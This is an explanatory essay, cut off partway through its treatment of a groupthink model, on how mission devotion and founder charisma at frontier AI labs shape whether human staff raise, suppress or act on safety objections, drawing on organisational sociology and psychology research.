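# How Mission Fervor and Charismatic Leadership Affect Safety Dissent Inside AI Labs

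## What counts as safety dissent, and what do mission and charisma mean here?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The best known in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The founders of all four have described advanced AI as both a great opportunity and a serious danger, and many employees joined because they shared this view. Some later concluded that a particular model, test or release plan was unsafe, and had to decide what to do about it.

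Whether such people speak up, and whether anyone changes course when they do, depends on many ordinary things, such as the manager, the deadline, stock options and the law. These labs also have two less ordinary features. Their stated missions are unusually grand, in most cases concerning all of humanity, and several have founders whom staff credit with unusual foresight. Sociologists and management researchers have studied both features in other settings, from religious movements to start-ups, but no study has directly measured their effect on safety objections inside AI labs. Applying the older research to these labs requires using "dissent", "mission" and "charisma" more precisely than people do in everyday speech.

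### Safety dissent

Safety dissent is an objection by someone inside a lab that a decision, practice or product creates unacceptable danger. The objector need not work on a safety team. An engineer dissents on safety when she writes to her manager that the tests for dangerous capabilities needed six weeks and got one, and so does a board director who opposes a release as too dangerous. The danger may be to a few users next month or to everyone in ten years, and the objection counts even if it is mistaken.

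Disputes over pay, politics or military contracts fall outside the definition, though disputes over military contracts can be hard to separate from safety dissent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. In an open letter, they argued that Google should not be in the business of war. That is a moral objection to the customer and the purpose, and it would apply even if the software worked perfectly. If an engineer had objected to the same contract because the software would mistake civilians for fighters, that would have been safety dissent.

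The distinction matters because a company might tolerate petitions about politics but ignore technical warnings, or the reverse. The objector's interests also differ. An employee who wins an argument about pay benefits personally, while a successful safety objection mostly benefits strangers and leaves the objector with most of the burden.

### Exit, voice and silence

The usual terms for how unhappy members of an organisation respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. One of his starting points was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though shippers could send their goods by lorry. He argued that this competition didn't force the railway to improve because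 the shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and the railway lost the customers most likely to complain.

The same thing could happen at an AI lab. A sought-after researcher with doubts about her employer can often find work at a competitor or a nonprofit, and each such departure leaves fewer people in the building who share the doubts. Departures are also hard to read. Managers learn that somebody was unhappy, but unless the leaver explains herself they do not learn why. (Hirschman thought that loyalty alters the choice between leaving and complaining; how it does so among people devoted to a mission is a matter for evidence.)

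Voice here means raising a concern with people who could act on it. A memo to the head of research counts, but complaining to a colleague who has no say in the matter does not. Whistleblowing is voice directed at outsiders, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, usually because the whistleblower thinks that managers caused the problem or will not fix it. It tends to be riskier than a memo, since the person may lose their job or break a confidentiality agreement. Exit means leaving the lab, and someone who resigns also uses voice if they publish their reasons.

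Silence means withholding a concern. It is the hardest of these to study because outsiders can't easily tell why a lab has no recorded objections. Its staff may have found nothing wrong, missed a problem, or noticed one and kept quiet. A rise in complaints is also ambiguous, since the company may have become more reckless or its employees less afraid.

### Authority, charisma and mission

The German sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey when nobody is forcing them. He defined authority as power that subordinates accept as legitimate, and he distinguished three grounds for that acceptance.

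Under traditional authority, people obey because they and their parents always have, as subjects obey a hereditary king. Under legal-rational authority, they obey an office. A tax inspector can demand documents because the law gives inspectors that power, but the law also limits what the inspector may ask for, and the power ends when the inspector leaves the post. Under charismatic authority, people obey a particular person because they believe he or she has exceptional gifts. Weber called these ideal types, meaning simplified models, and expected real cases to mix them.

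The chief executive of an AI lab always has some legal-rational authority, because a board or a parent company made the appointment, and may also have charisma. If he tells a researcher to skip a test, she may comply because company policy leaves that decision to him, or because he has been right about every large bet so far and she assumes he sees something she does not. She is responding to charisma only in the second case, though her behaviour looks the same in both.

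Weber took the word "charisma" from the Greek for a gift of grace, which Paul used in his letters to early Christian communities. He used it to describe a relation between leaders and followers, although in ordinary speech it has come to mean personal charm. Charismatic authority exists when followers recognise a leader as extraordinary, whether or not the leader is. Even a poor speaker can therefore have a great deal of it. The same founder may be a visionary to the first fifty employees and just the boss to recent hires. Followers can also withdraw their recognition, so a charismatic leader has to keep producing successes. Weber thought this instability pushes charismatic groups towards fixed offices and rules, a process he called routinization.

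Some psychologists have defined charismatic leaders as leaders who get people to follow them. Under that definition, charisma reduces objections by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. A fair test has to identify charisma in some other way, for example by asking employees what they believe about the leader's abilities before looking at who objects to what.

Mission fervor is an intense shared belief that the organisation's goal matters more than ordinary work or private interest. A mission statement is not evidence of it, since nearly every large company has one. Mission fervor often occurs alongside faith in a leader, but an employee can believe in the mission and doubt the people in charge of it. According to TIME, Dario Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which sets out the lab's commitments on safety, while he was its vice president for research. He later left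 and started a rival lab with colleagues.

### The labs, and who can dismiss their chiefs

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers and engineers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company and can replace them at any time. Those directors can dismiss Altman as chief executive. But the two boards had almost the same members after a reorganisation in October 2025, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

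Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others, all formerly of OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the company's mission as developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO* reports that Amodei told an interviewer the trust could remove him as chief executive this way.

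Anthropic's founders kept much of their power when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that this share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust's power over Amodei is secure only while his co-founders or a large part of the staff are unwilling to overrule it.

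Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The lab, now Google DeepMind, describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. It is a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet's management can replace its head without consulting an outside trustee. Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president, took over running the lab, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*.

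Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe, and in 2026 he merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, where he has about 85% of the votes. Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) explained that only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman. He owns most of that class, so he can't be removed without his own consent.

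Musk is therefore formally the hardest of these leaders to dismiss, and whoever runs Google DeepMind is probably the easiest. But job security is a poor measure of charisma, because a founder with a majority of the votes can stay in office after the staff have lost faith in him, and a leader with no shares may command great devotion. Companies sometimes present legal control as if it followed from personal gifts. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This resembles Weber's idea of charismatic authority, but Anthropic was explaining a share structure to investors, so the sentence is poor evidence of what its employees believe.

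### From a danger to a changed decision

For an objection to make anyone safer, someone has to notice the danger and raise it with people who could act on it. Those people then have to understand the concern, weigh it seriously, and act on it, for example by delaying a release or adding a safeguard.

An invented example gives a feel for the arithmetic. Suppose that staff at some lab notice a real danger with a chance of 0.8, that someone who notices it raises it with a chance of 0.5, that managers give what they are told a proper hearing with a chance of 0.6, and that they act on what they have heard with a chance of 0.3. The chance that a danger changes a decision is the product:

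0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.072

Out of 100 dangers, staff notice 80 and raise 40. Managers properly hear 24 of those and act on about 7.

If people at the lab raised all the dangers they noticed instead of half, the number that lead to a change would rise to 14 in 100. With everything else as before, the figure would be 9 if people noticed every danger, 12 if every danger raised were heard, and 24 if managers acted on every real danger they heard about. Managers' action is the weakest link and leaves the most room for improvement, but in this example a hotline or a campaign to encourage speaking up would not strengthen it.

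The example treats these chances as fixed, but in practice a low rate of action can make employees less likely to raise concerns. Those who see three warnings lead to no action may not bother with a fourth. The example also counts only real dangers, while some objections are mistaken. Managers who listen carefully to a false alarm and then go ahead have done their job.

Outsiders mostly see staff raise concerns, through resignations, open letters and leaks, and rarely see how labs hear those concerns. At least some documents describe who makes the final decision. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the Foundation can halt a release even when the model meets the company's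 own safety thresholds. For Anthropic, Stokel-Walker found no clear statement in the prospectus of who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. So at OpenAI, and possibly elsewhere, the person whose judgement staff may admire most also decides what happens to their objections.

Mission and charisma could affect each of these steps differently. Someone who joined a lab out of fear of an AI catastrophe probably looks harder for danger than someone who came for the salary. When she finds it, she may feel obliged to speak up, or she may hold back because a scandal would hurt the lab she considers the least bad. A founder who shares her fears may listen closely, but if everyone credits him with rare foresight, he and the managers around him may assume he has already thought of her concern.

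These effects can cancel out. Suppose that in the invented lab, devotion to the mission increases the chance of raising a noticed danger from 0.5 to 0.7, while confidence in the founder reduces the chance of a proper hearing from 0.6 to 0.4. Staff now raise 56 of every 100 dangers, up from 40, and a visitor would think the lab much more open. But the number of changed decisions falls from 7.2 to 6.7.

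## How do AI labs build such strong commitment?

Some people are already devoted to the mission when AI labs hire them. A researcher who has worried about an AI catastrophe since university doesn't need to be persuaded that the work matters. But employers can also create or strengthen devotion. Researchers have observed this in settings as different as start-ups and rural communes, and most of the methods are ordinary, such as choosing whom to admit and what to praise.

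### Start-ups that hired for love

In 1994 the organisational researchers James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan began interviewing founders of young technology firms in Silicon Valley for the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. They explain in *The Road Taken* (1996) that they wanted companies young enough for the founders to remember the early days and big enough to need some way of managing people, so they chose firms at most ten years old with at least ten employees. They found 676 such firms, approached 250 and persuaded 100 to take part. Later rounds brought the total above 170.

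The researchers asked each founder whether they had started with a model of the organisation in mind. One recalled with admiration that Bill Hewlett, co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, still flipped hamburgers at the company picnic. Another described his model as "you work, you get paid". The researchers then coded the answers for what would attach employees to the firm (attachment), what would keep their work on track (control), and what the firm would look for in a recruit (selection).

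These answers allow 36 combinations, but many founders' answers fell into just five, which the researchers treated as basic models. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) had enough information to classify 156 firms.

| Model | Attachment | Control | Selection | Firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Peers and culture | Skills for the task | 49 |
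| Star | Challenging work | Professional standards | Long-term potential | 13 |
| Commitment | Love, or a sense of belonging | Peers and culture | Fit with the group | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Formal procedures | Skills for the task | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Direct oversight by the boss | Skills for the task | 5 |

The other 70 founders' descriptions matched none of the five. The commitment firms are the sample's clearest examples of a high-commitment workplace, which binds people through shared values and close ties more than through pay or supervision.

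Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001, when the dot-com crash was well under way. Of the 154 firms whose survival they could analyse, 28 failed, and none of those had a commitment founder. Commitment firms went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms. After listing, however, the star firms grew fastest in market value.

Eleven firms is a small group, though. The overall failure rate was about 18%, and if each of the eleven had run that risk, the chance that all of them would survive was:

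(1 − 0.18)¹¹ ≈ 0.11

So luck alone would produce the clean record about one time in nine. The stock-market result is less likely to be due to chance. *Walking the Talk*, another study of technology start-ups, links both the leaders' stated values and their actual personnel practices to more stock-market listings and fewer failures.

A firm's risk of failure was about three times as high if its chief executive at the time of the interviews described a different model from the founder's. Hiring a chief executive from outside made no appreciable difference to that risk by itself. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, found that more people quit firms that had changed model. The extra departures seemed to come mostly from the longest-serving staff, which they attributed to "old guard disenchantment". However, they couldn't date the changes exactly, so some firms may have changed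 model because people were already leaving.

Hannan told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better as a company grows, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous". OpenAI and Anthropic both started as small groups of like-minded people and now employ thousands, so each has faced this problem.

The Stanford researchers did not measure dissent, such as whether employees warned their managers about a faulty product or what happened to those who did. A firm might go public quickly because its staff caught problems early, or because nobody wanted to be the one who slowed it down. The researchers also relied on founders and managers to describe each firm, and Baron and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have experienced it differently.

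### What kept communes together

The Stanford founders talked about love but said little about how to produce it. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter had studied that question earlier by comparing nineteenth-century American communes that lasted with ones that soon fell apart. She counted a commune as successful if it survived for 25 years, roughly a generation.

Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, traced the difference to six mechanisms, which work in pairs. Members stay if leaving would waste what they have given up to belong, such as alcohol or sex (sacrifice), and the property or labour they have put in and can't take back (investment). They grow attached to one another by loosening their ties to outsiders (renunciation) and by sharing work, meals and ceremonies (communion). They come to accept the group's rules by exposing their private faults to it, for instance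 in public confession (mortification), and by feeling that they belong to something far greater than themselves. Kanter called this last mechanism surrender in 1968 and transcendence in her 1972 book.

*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) collects later scholars' criticisms of Kanter's work. Andelson pointed out that Kanter counted a commune's mechanisms without knowing how strong each one was. Hall reanalysed her data and found that a common ethnic background and a shared religious belief were both associated with stronger commitment, which suggests that some communes had an advantage before they adopted any practices. Sosis and Bressler found support for part of Kanter's account. In data on 277 communes, the demands associated with the longest survival were those that a half-hearted member would find hard to fake, such as wearing a uniform or giving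 up possessions.

For the study of dissent, the most important objection to the 25-year test is that a commune can last for decades without achieving anything its members joined for, or while ignoring people who warn that the well is contaminated. Rubin and colleagues instead asked existing communities how satisfied they were with their own decision-making. In 215 responses, the way a community made decisions mattered more to that satisfaction than anything else they tested. This result is nearly true by definition, since they measured success by asking about decisions, but their measure at least distinguishes a group that works well from one that only keeps its members.

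Kanter also studied the communes of the 1960s and 1970s. She found that communes whose members mainly wanted to escape society tended to fail, according to *Commitment and Community*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her book. Those that set out to serve society lasted much longer and were choosier about whom they let in. AI labs are much closer to this second kind.

### Culture in place of supervision

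A company's culture can have some of the same effect as celibacy, which it can't ask of its engineers. *Leading by Leveraging Culture* (Chatman and Cha, 2003) defines culture as shared values and norms, and treats norms as a form of social control. In its example from Nordstrom, an American department store, a salesman named Lance showed Chatman nine pairs of shoes but did not have the ones she wanted. His colleague Howard found them at a competitor and had them sent to her home. Chatman then overheard Howard telling Lance, "You really let us down." Howard was not Lance's boss, and no rule required anyone to order shoes from another shop.

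The value of a norm like this depends on the behavior it encourages. Chatman and Cha also describe the Hawthorne plant of Western Electric, where workers shunned colleagues who produced too much as well as those who produced too little. By the same logic, many of a lab's staff will hold one another to whatever they admire, whether caution or speed, without being paid to do so.

According to Chatman and Cha, a culture is strong when people agree about what matters and care about it intensely. If they care but disagree, the result is "warring factions". OpenAI has at times fitted that description better than that of a united group. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel (2023) report in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that Altman called the company's competing camps "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff.

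Chatman's frequent co-author O'Reilly compared cults, religious groups and companies with strong cultures, and found that they use the same techniques. People first take part in small ways, which lead to larger ones. Managers keep explaining what the work means, colleagues send consistent signals about how to behave, and people who respond get recognition. Cisco and Nordstrom, two of Chatman and Cha's examples, use such methods to sell network equipment and shoes, so an AI lab's use of them is not evidence of anything sinister.

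In *Engineering Culture*, first published in 1992, the ethnographer Gideon Kunda (2006) studied how employees experienced efforts to build commitment in the engineering division of a large American technology company he calls Tech. Tech presented itself as informal and flexible, but Kunda argued that it steered its engineers through their beliefs and feelings about their work, which he called normative control. Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control* describes the methods, which included carefully staged messages from leaders, in-house publications and trained experts on the company's own culture. Tech built these up as it grew from a few hundred people to tens of thousands.

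The sociologist Richard Scott, commenting on the book, notes that employees at Tech felt the pressure even though many knew the company was manipulating them and privately kept their distance from its ideology. This makes devotion hard to judge from outside. An engineer who repeats the mission at every meeting may believe it, or may have learned that people at her company talk this way.

### The same methods in the labs

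OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, states that the organisation's primary duty is to humanity. It promises that if another careful project gets close to artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Hao (2020), in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, reported that the company also used the Charter to assess its staff. An internal document on career levels listed expectations for culture beside those for engineering and research. At one level, employees had to understand and internalise the Charter. At a higher level, they had to make sure their teams' projects were consistent with it, and near the top they had to hold other people to it.

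This is good evidence, because Hao quoted the document itself. It clearly fits O'Reilly's description of rewards tied to belief. It is also the closest thing on record at the labs to Kanter's mortification, because a manager had to judge how far an employee had taken the Charter to heart. But the same requirement could help a dissenter. The Charter contains safety commitments, so a senior researcher whose job is to hold colleagues to it has written grounds for objecting to a rushed release. The document Hao quoted dates from when OpenAI had little more than a hundred employees, so it is weak evidence about how the company grades people today.

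Hao's wider claim, that OpenAI was preoccupied with secrecy and staff loyalty, rests instead on three days at the office and interviews with nearly three dozen people, many of whom would not let her use their names. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on interviews with about 260 people, including more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. With that many sources, the claim is unlikely to be invented, but readers still can't check which of them held a grudge.

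Hiring for belief is easiest to document at Anthropic, whose application forms have asked candidates to explain in writing why they want to work there. Most employers ask something similar, and candidates know what to write. Still, Anthropic's mission is so public that many people who think it is silly will never apply. Kevin Roose spent weeks among Anthropic's staff for *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023) and found widespread fear of AI and close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. xAI's job advertisements have instead stressed engineering excellence and people who enjoy challenging themselves, which sounds more like the Stanford project's engineering model than its commitment model.

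Founders keep explaining the work to employees after they join. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spends a third or more of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks he speaks to the company from a three- or four-page document about what is happening at Anthropic and in the world. Employees call these talks Dario Vision Quests, a name he says he did not choose. He and Altman have also published long essays about the future that AI will bring, which reach recruits and employees as well as the public. Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote in a 2013 blog post called *Successful people* that the most successful founders "are on a mission to create something closer to a religion."

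The accounts of ritual are more colourful but less reliable. In 2019 OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman held his wedding ceremony at the office. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, officiated, and a robotic hand carried the rings. Brockman spoke openly about the ceremony. Hao and Warzel also report that Sutskever led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a 2022 holiday party and, citing two unnamed people, that he burned a wooden effigy of a badly behaved AI at a company leadership retreat. If these accounts are right, they show communion and some transcendence. They could also show people having fun at a party, and nobody has asked a proper sample of those present how they saw these events.

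A 2017 grant disclosure is an unusually plain record of friendships between labs, funders and safety researchers. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025. The disclosure covers a handful of people almost a decade ago, so we can't infer from it how many of today's employees live with colleagues. Most accounts of shared houses in the San Francisco AI scene are anecdotes.

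Where such overlaps exist, they could matter more than any chant. The communes Kanter studied had to ask members to give up outside friends, but a lab in a small professional world doesn't have to, because a researcher's friends, housemates and possible future employers may already be the same thirty people. Objecting to a colleague's project can then affect her life at home as well as at work.

Long hours are both a sacrifice and an investment. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay he published after about a year at the company, Calvin French-Owen (2025) describes the weeks before the launch of its coding agent, Codex. He worked until eleven or midnight most nights, returned to the office at seven in the morning, and worked most weekends. He wrote under his own name and with affection for the company. Reports that 80-hour weeks were common across OpenAI in 2025 came from unnamed employees.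 Long hours have many other causes, including competition and the prospect of getting rich, so on their own they are weak evidence of belief.

French-Owen also called OpenAI very secretive. He could not tell people in any detail what he was working on, and the company restricted access to some of its internal message boards. OpenAI has ordinary commercial reasons for this, but secrecy can have a side effect similar to renunciation. An employee can't easily discuss a doubt about a model with her sister or an old professor, so only her coworkers can tell her whether she is being reasonable.

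### How far the word "cult" fits

People who dislike the labs sometimes call them cults, and so do some who have worked in them. The Stanford researchers, Baron and colleagues, used the term "autocratic cult variant" for a model favored by about 3% of the founders they studied. These founders wanted to bind employees through love and hire them for fit, as in the commitment model, but to control the work personally. The term is more useful than the insult because an observer can check whether employees who love the company answer to one another or to one person.

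The label "cult" is hard to apply to AI labs in general. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment* gives the example of the Hare Krishna movement, which expects converts to give up the company of non-devotees. No frontier lab is known to demand anything like that, and a researcher who leaves one can usually get a highly paid job at another or, like Anthropic's founders, start a rival.

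The numbers point the same way. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that about 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, against 67% at OpenAI. The average firm in the Stanford project lost about 13% of its staff a year, which would leave 76% after two years. New recruits tend to leave faster than established staff, so the comparison is rough and probably a little unfair to the labs. Even so, Anthropic kept its people about as well as an ordinary Silicon Valley start-up of the early 1990s, and OpenAI somewhat less well. (Whether shares and exit agreements held some of them in place is a separate matter.)

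When people can easily leave a lab, departures can make the remaining staff more devoted on average. Suppose a lab has 60 believers and 40 doubters. If a tenth of the believers and half of the doubters leave in a year, 54 believers and 20 doubters remain. The believers' share has risen from 60% to 73%, although nobody has changed their mind. A visitor at the end of that year might well attribute the staff's conviction to the lab's talks and slogans, when it came mostly from doubters leaving.

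## Does devotion to a mission make people speak up or stay silent?

Devoted staff may speak up more than indifferent colleagues because they have more reason to complain when the organisation goes wrong, or less because they have more to lose by admitting that it has. Both predictions have serious defenders and some evidence.

Most of the evidence concerns organizational identification, the degree to which people treat membership of an organization as part of who they are. It overlaps with mission fervor, but one can exist without the other. A researcher may care intensely about preventing an AI catastrophe and see her employer as a means of doing so, while an engineer at the same company may be proud to work somewhere famous but care little about its mission.

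### Why loyal people might object more

Hirschman thought loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, so they look for ways to fix what bothers them. If the shippers who cared most about good service had felt some loyalty to the Nigerian railway, more of them would have stayed long enough to complain. He also expected loyal members' complaints to be more effective because they can threaten to leave. The threat works only if they can leave but don't do so lightly, so it would have little effect coming from a researcher who has changed labs three times in four years.

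This argument depends on the loyal member seeing that something is wrong and wanting to change it. But psychologists have long known that people who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms. In *On Being Both With Us and Against Us*, Packer (2008) proposed the normative conflict model to explain when they don't. He argued that they challenge a norm when they think it is harming the group. He called this dissent and distinguished it from disengagement, in which people ignore a norm because they have stopped caring about the group. If an engineer with weak ties to her lab thinks a release is reckless, she may say nothing and look for another job. An engineer with strong ties is more likely to object. But if neither sees a problem, the one with strong ties will probably defend the release more enthusiastically.

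Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, first tested the model by asking people to recall disagreements within their groups. Those who identified strongly with their group reported that they had spoken up for its sake. This is weak evidence by itself, since most people remember their own motives favorably. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which members thought about how a group norm could harm either the group or individuals. Strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to individuals.

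If the same holds at a lab, whether devoted staff object to a decision depends heavily on how they see it. Suppose managers cut the time for safety tests from six weeks to one. Devoted testers may put up with this if they see it mainly as a burden on themselves, but they have a reason to object if they see it as a betrayal of the lab's purpose. The model applies less clearly to harm to outsiders, because at most companies a danger to strangers is not obviously a danger to the group. A lab that exists to benefit humanity is unusual because hurting the public would violate its own mission.

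*Loyal rebels?* (2017) applied the model to constructive deviance in the workplace, where employees break an organisation's rules for its own good. Among working adults, stronger identification was associated with more constructive deviance only when people felt strong discomfort about the conflict. So a manager who calms worried employees with a convincing explanation may also remove their motive to object, even if the explanation is wrong.

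### How much more do committed employees say?

Ruan and Chen (2021), in *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, pooled 40 studies and found that employees who identify more with their organisation also speak up more. The link varied with employees' education and with how researchers measured identification and speaking up, but it did not differ significantly between cultures.

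The psychologist Michael Riketta combined earlier studies in 2005 and found a correlation of about 0.35 between identification with an organization and helpful behaviour beyond the job description. Voice is only one kind of such behaviour, so the figure is a rough guide. At that correlation, identification accounts for about 12% of the variation in helpful behaviour. If both traits follow a bell curve, around 61% of employees with above-average identification are also above average in helpful behaviour, compared with 39% of the rest. A manager who used identification to predict who would speak up would therefore often be wrong.

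Even this may overstate the link between attachment to the company and speaking up, because in many studies the same employee rates both. Someone who is in a good mood, or wants to make a good impression, will give high ratings to each. Ruan and Chen found that this problem affected their results. Sidorenkov's *Associations of employees' identification and citizenship behavior in organization* likewise found that the link between identification and helpful behaviour depends strongly on whether employees, colleagues or supervisors do the rating.

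Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, reduced the problem by also collecting data from supervisors. Among 455 cadets at a South Korean military academy, those who identified more with the academy spoke up more, even after the researchers controlled for cadets' relationships with their leaders and how much support they felt. Cadets who spoke up more also tended to get better evaluations, and this link was stronger among those who identified more with the academy. Loyalty therefore seems to make people readier to speak and superiors readier to listen. But the academy's honour system explicitly encourages cadets to speak up, and attachment to a group generally has a stronger effect when members already believe that speaking up is safe and useful, so the result may not hold where superiors resent being told about problems.

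All of this concerns voice in general, and much of what researchers count as voice is suggestions. A common questionnaire has an item on whether an employee makes recommendations about issues that affect the work group, which could include the layout of the canteen. Safety dissent is closer to what researchers call prohibitive voice (warning about harmful practices) than to promotive voice (suggesting improvements).

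*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine) found that employees who make more suggestions tend to have better job performance, while those who give more warnings tend to have worse. This could mean that managers give lower ratings to people who bring bad news, or that people who struggle at work run into more problems to warn about. Either way, an ambitious employee who watches who gets ahead would learn to make suggestions and avoid giving warnings. Suggestions and warnings also differ in how they relate to psychological safety (the belief that one can speak without punishment) and to leaders' openness. So we can't assume that a correlation based largely on suggestions applies to an engineer who wants to stop a launch.

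### Why loyal people might look away

Employees sometimes do wrong to benefit their company rather than themselves. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell call this unethical pro-organizational behaviour, and it includes silence. For example, they asked people in a questionnaire whether they would hide information from the public if it could damage their organisation.

*Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010) reports two field studies in which employees who identified strongly with their company were more willing to act unethically to benefit it, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. According to KSL's *Professor*, Bingham said that managers had always regarded reciprocity as a good way to motivate people, and nobody had asked what employees would do to repay a generous company. Frontier labs treat their staff very well by most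 standards, so this combination of identification and reciprocity is probably common in them.

*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, a theoretical paper on the same behaviour, proposes that decent people can do it because attachment leads to "neutralization", in which they overlook the moral side of what they are doing. An employee who leaves an awkward test result out of a public report, for example, might think of it as tidying up a draft. The 2010 questionnaire measured willingness to act, and people can be more or less likely to act than they think.

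Hirschman had argued that people who go through a lot to join an organisation don't like to discover that it is a poor one, so they may deceive themselves and notice its decline late. He drew on a 1959 experiment in which Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read embarrassing material aloud before they could join a discussion group. The discussion was deliberately dull, yet the women who went through the most embarrassing initiation liked it best. Hirschman expected self-deception to delay both complaint and exit, but he thought that once such members admitted the truth, they would fight harder than anybody else to put things right.

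If he was right, people in a lab who gave up academic careers and most of their weekends would stay silent for a long time and then suddenly object loudly. That pattern is bad for safety even if total dissent is high, because an objection that could change a release a month beforehand often can't a year later.

Hirschman also saw that some members can't escape an organisation's mistakes by leaving. An official who resigns over a war, for example, still lives in the country that is fighting it. Such a person may decide to stay to prevent the worst, and Hirschman observed that this reason for staying gets stronger as the organisation gets worse. An employee who fears an AI catastrophe is in the same position. She can always tell herself that her influence will count in the next decision, so it would be foolish to risk it by objecting to this one.

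Zookeepers offer a useful comparison, because many are devoted to their work and few get rich from it. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt the work was their calling found more meaning in it and were more willing to sacrifice pay, comfort and free time. They also held their zoo to a higher standard.

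Those sacrifices weaken a dissenter's bargaining position. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Thompson suggests that managers may pay workers who see their job as a calling less because they know these workers won't quit. By Hirschman's reasoning, managers could ignore their complaints for the same reason. Yet Thompson also warns that these employees can become "a thorn in management's side". When they disagree with a decision, he says, they feel moral outrage as well as disappointment.

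In the 2010 study by Umphress and colleagues, employees who were attached to their company were willing to protect it, whereas the zookeepers in Bunderson and Thompson's study who were attached to their kind of work judged their employer by it. The same distinction probably matters at AI labs. If both could be measured, I would expect fear of an AI catastrophe to predict warnings better than pride in the lab does.

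### When a whole team looks away

So far this section has considered how a devoted employee deceives herself on her own. *Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou (2013), models mathematically how colleagues affect one another's denial. Bénabou took the title from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used the term in 1972 to describe how cohesive groups of officials had explained away warnings before disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Later scholars criticised Janis's reading of those cases, but Bénabou's model does not depend on it.

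In the model, each member of a team decides whether to work on a shared project. Her final payoff is:

payoff = θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × colleagues' average effort]

Here θ is the project's true quality, which may be negative, and effort is either 1 or 0. The weight α is how much of her payoff depends on her own effort, and 1 − α is how much depends on her colleagues. Working also lowers her payoff by a fixed amount, c.

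The whole team first sees the same news about the project, good or bad. Each member then accepts the news or denies it, for example by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Next she decides whether to work, and later she learns how the project turned out. In the meantime she feels hope or dread. Bénabou represents these feelings as s times the payoff she expects, so a larger s means they matter more to her. Nobody in the model punishes dissenters or has private information that others could copy, so if denial spreads, it must be for another reason.

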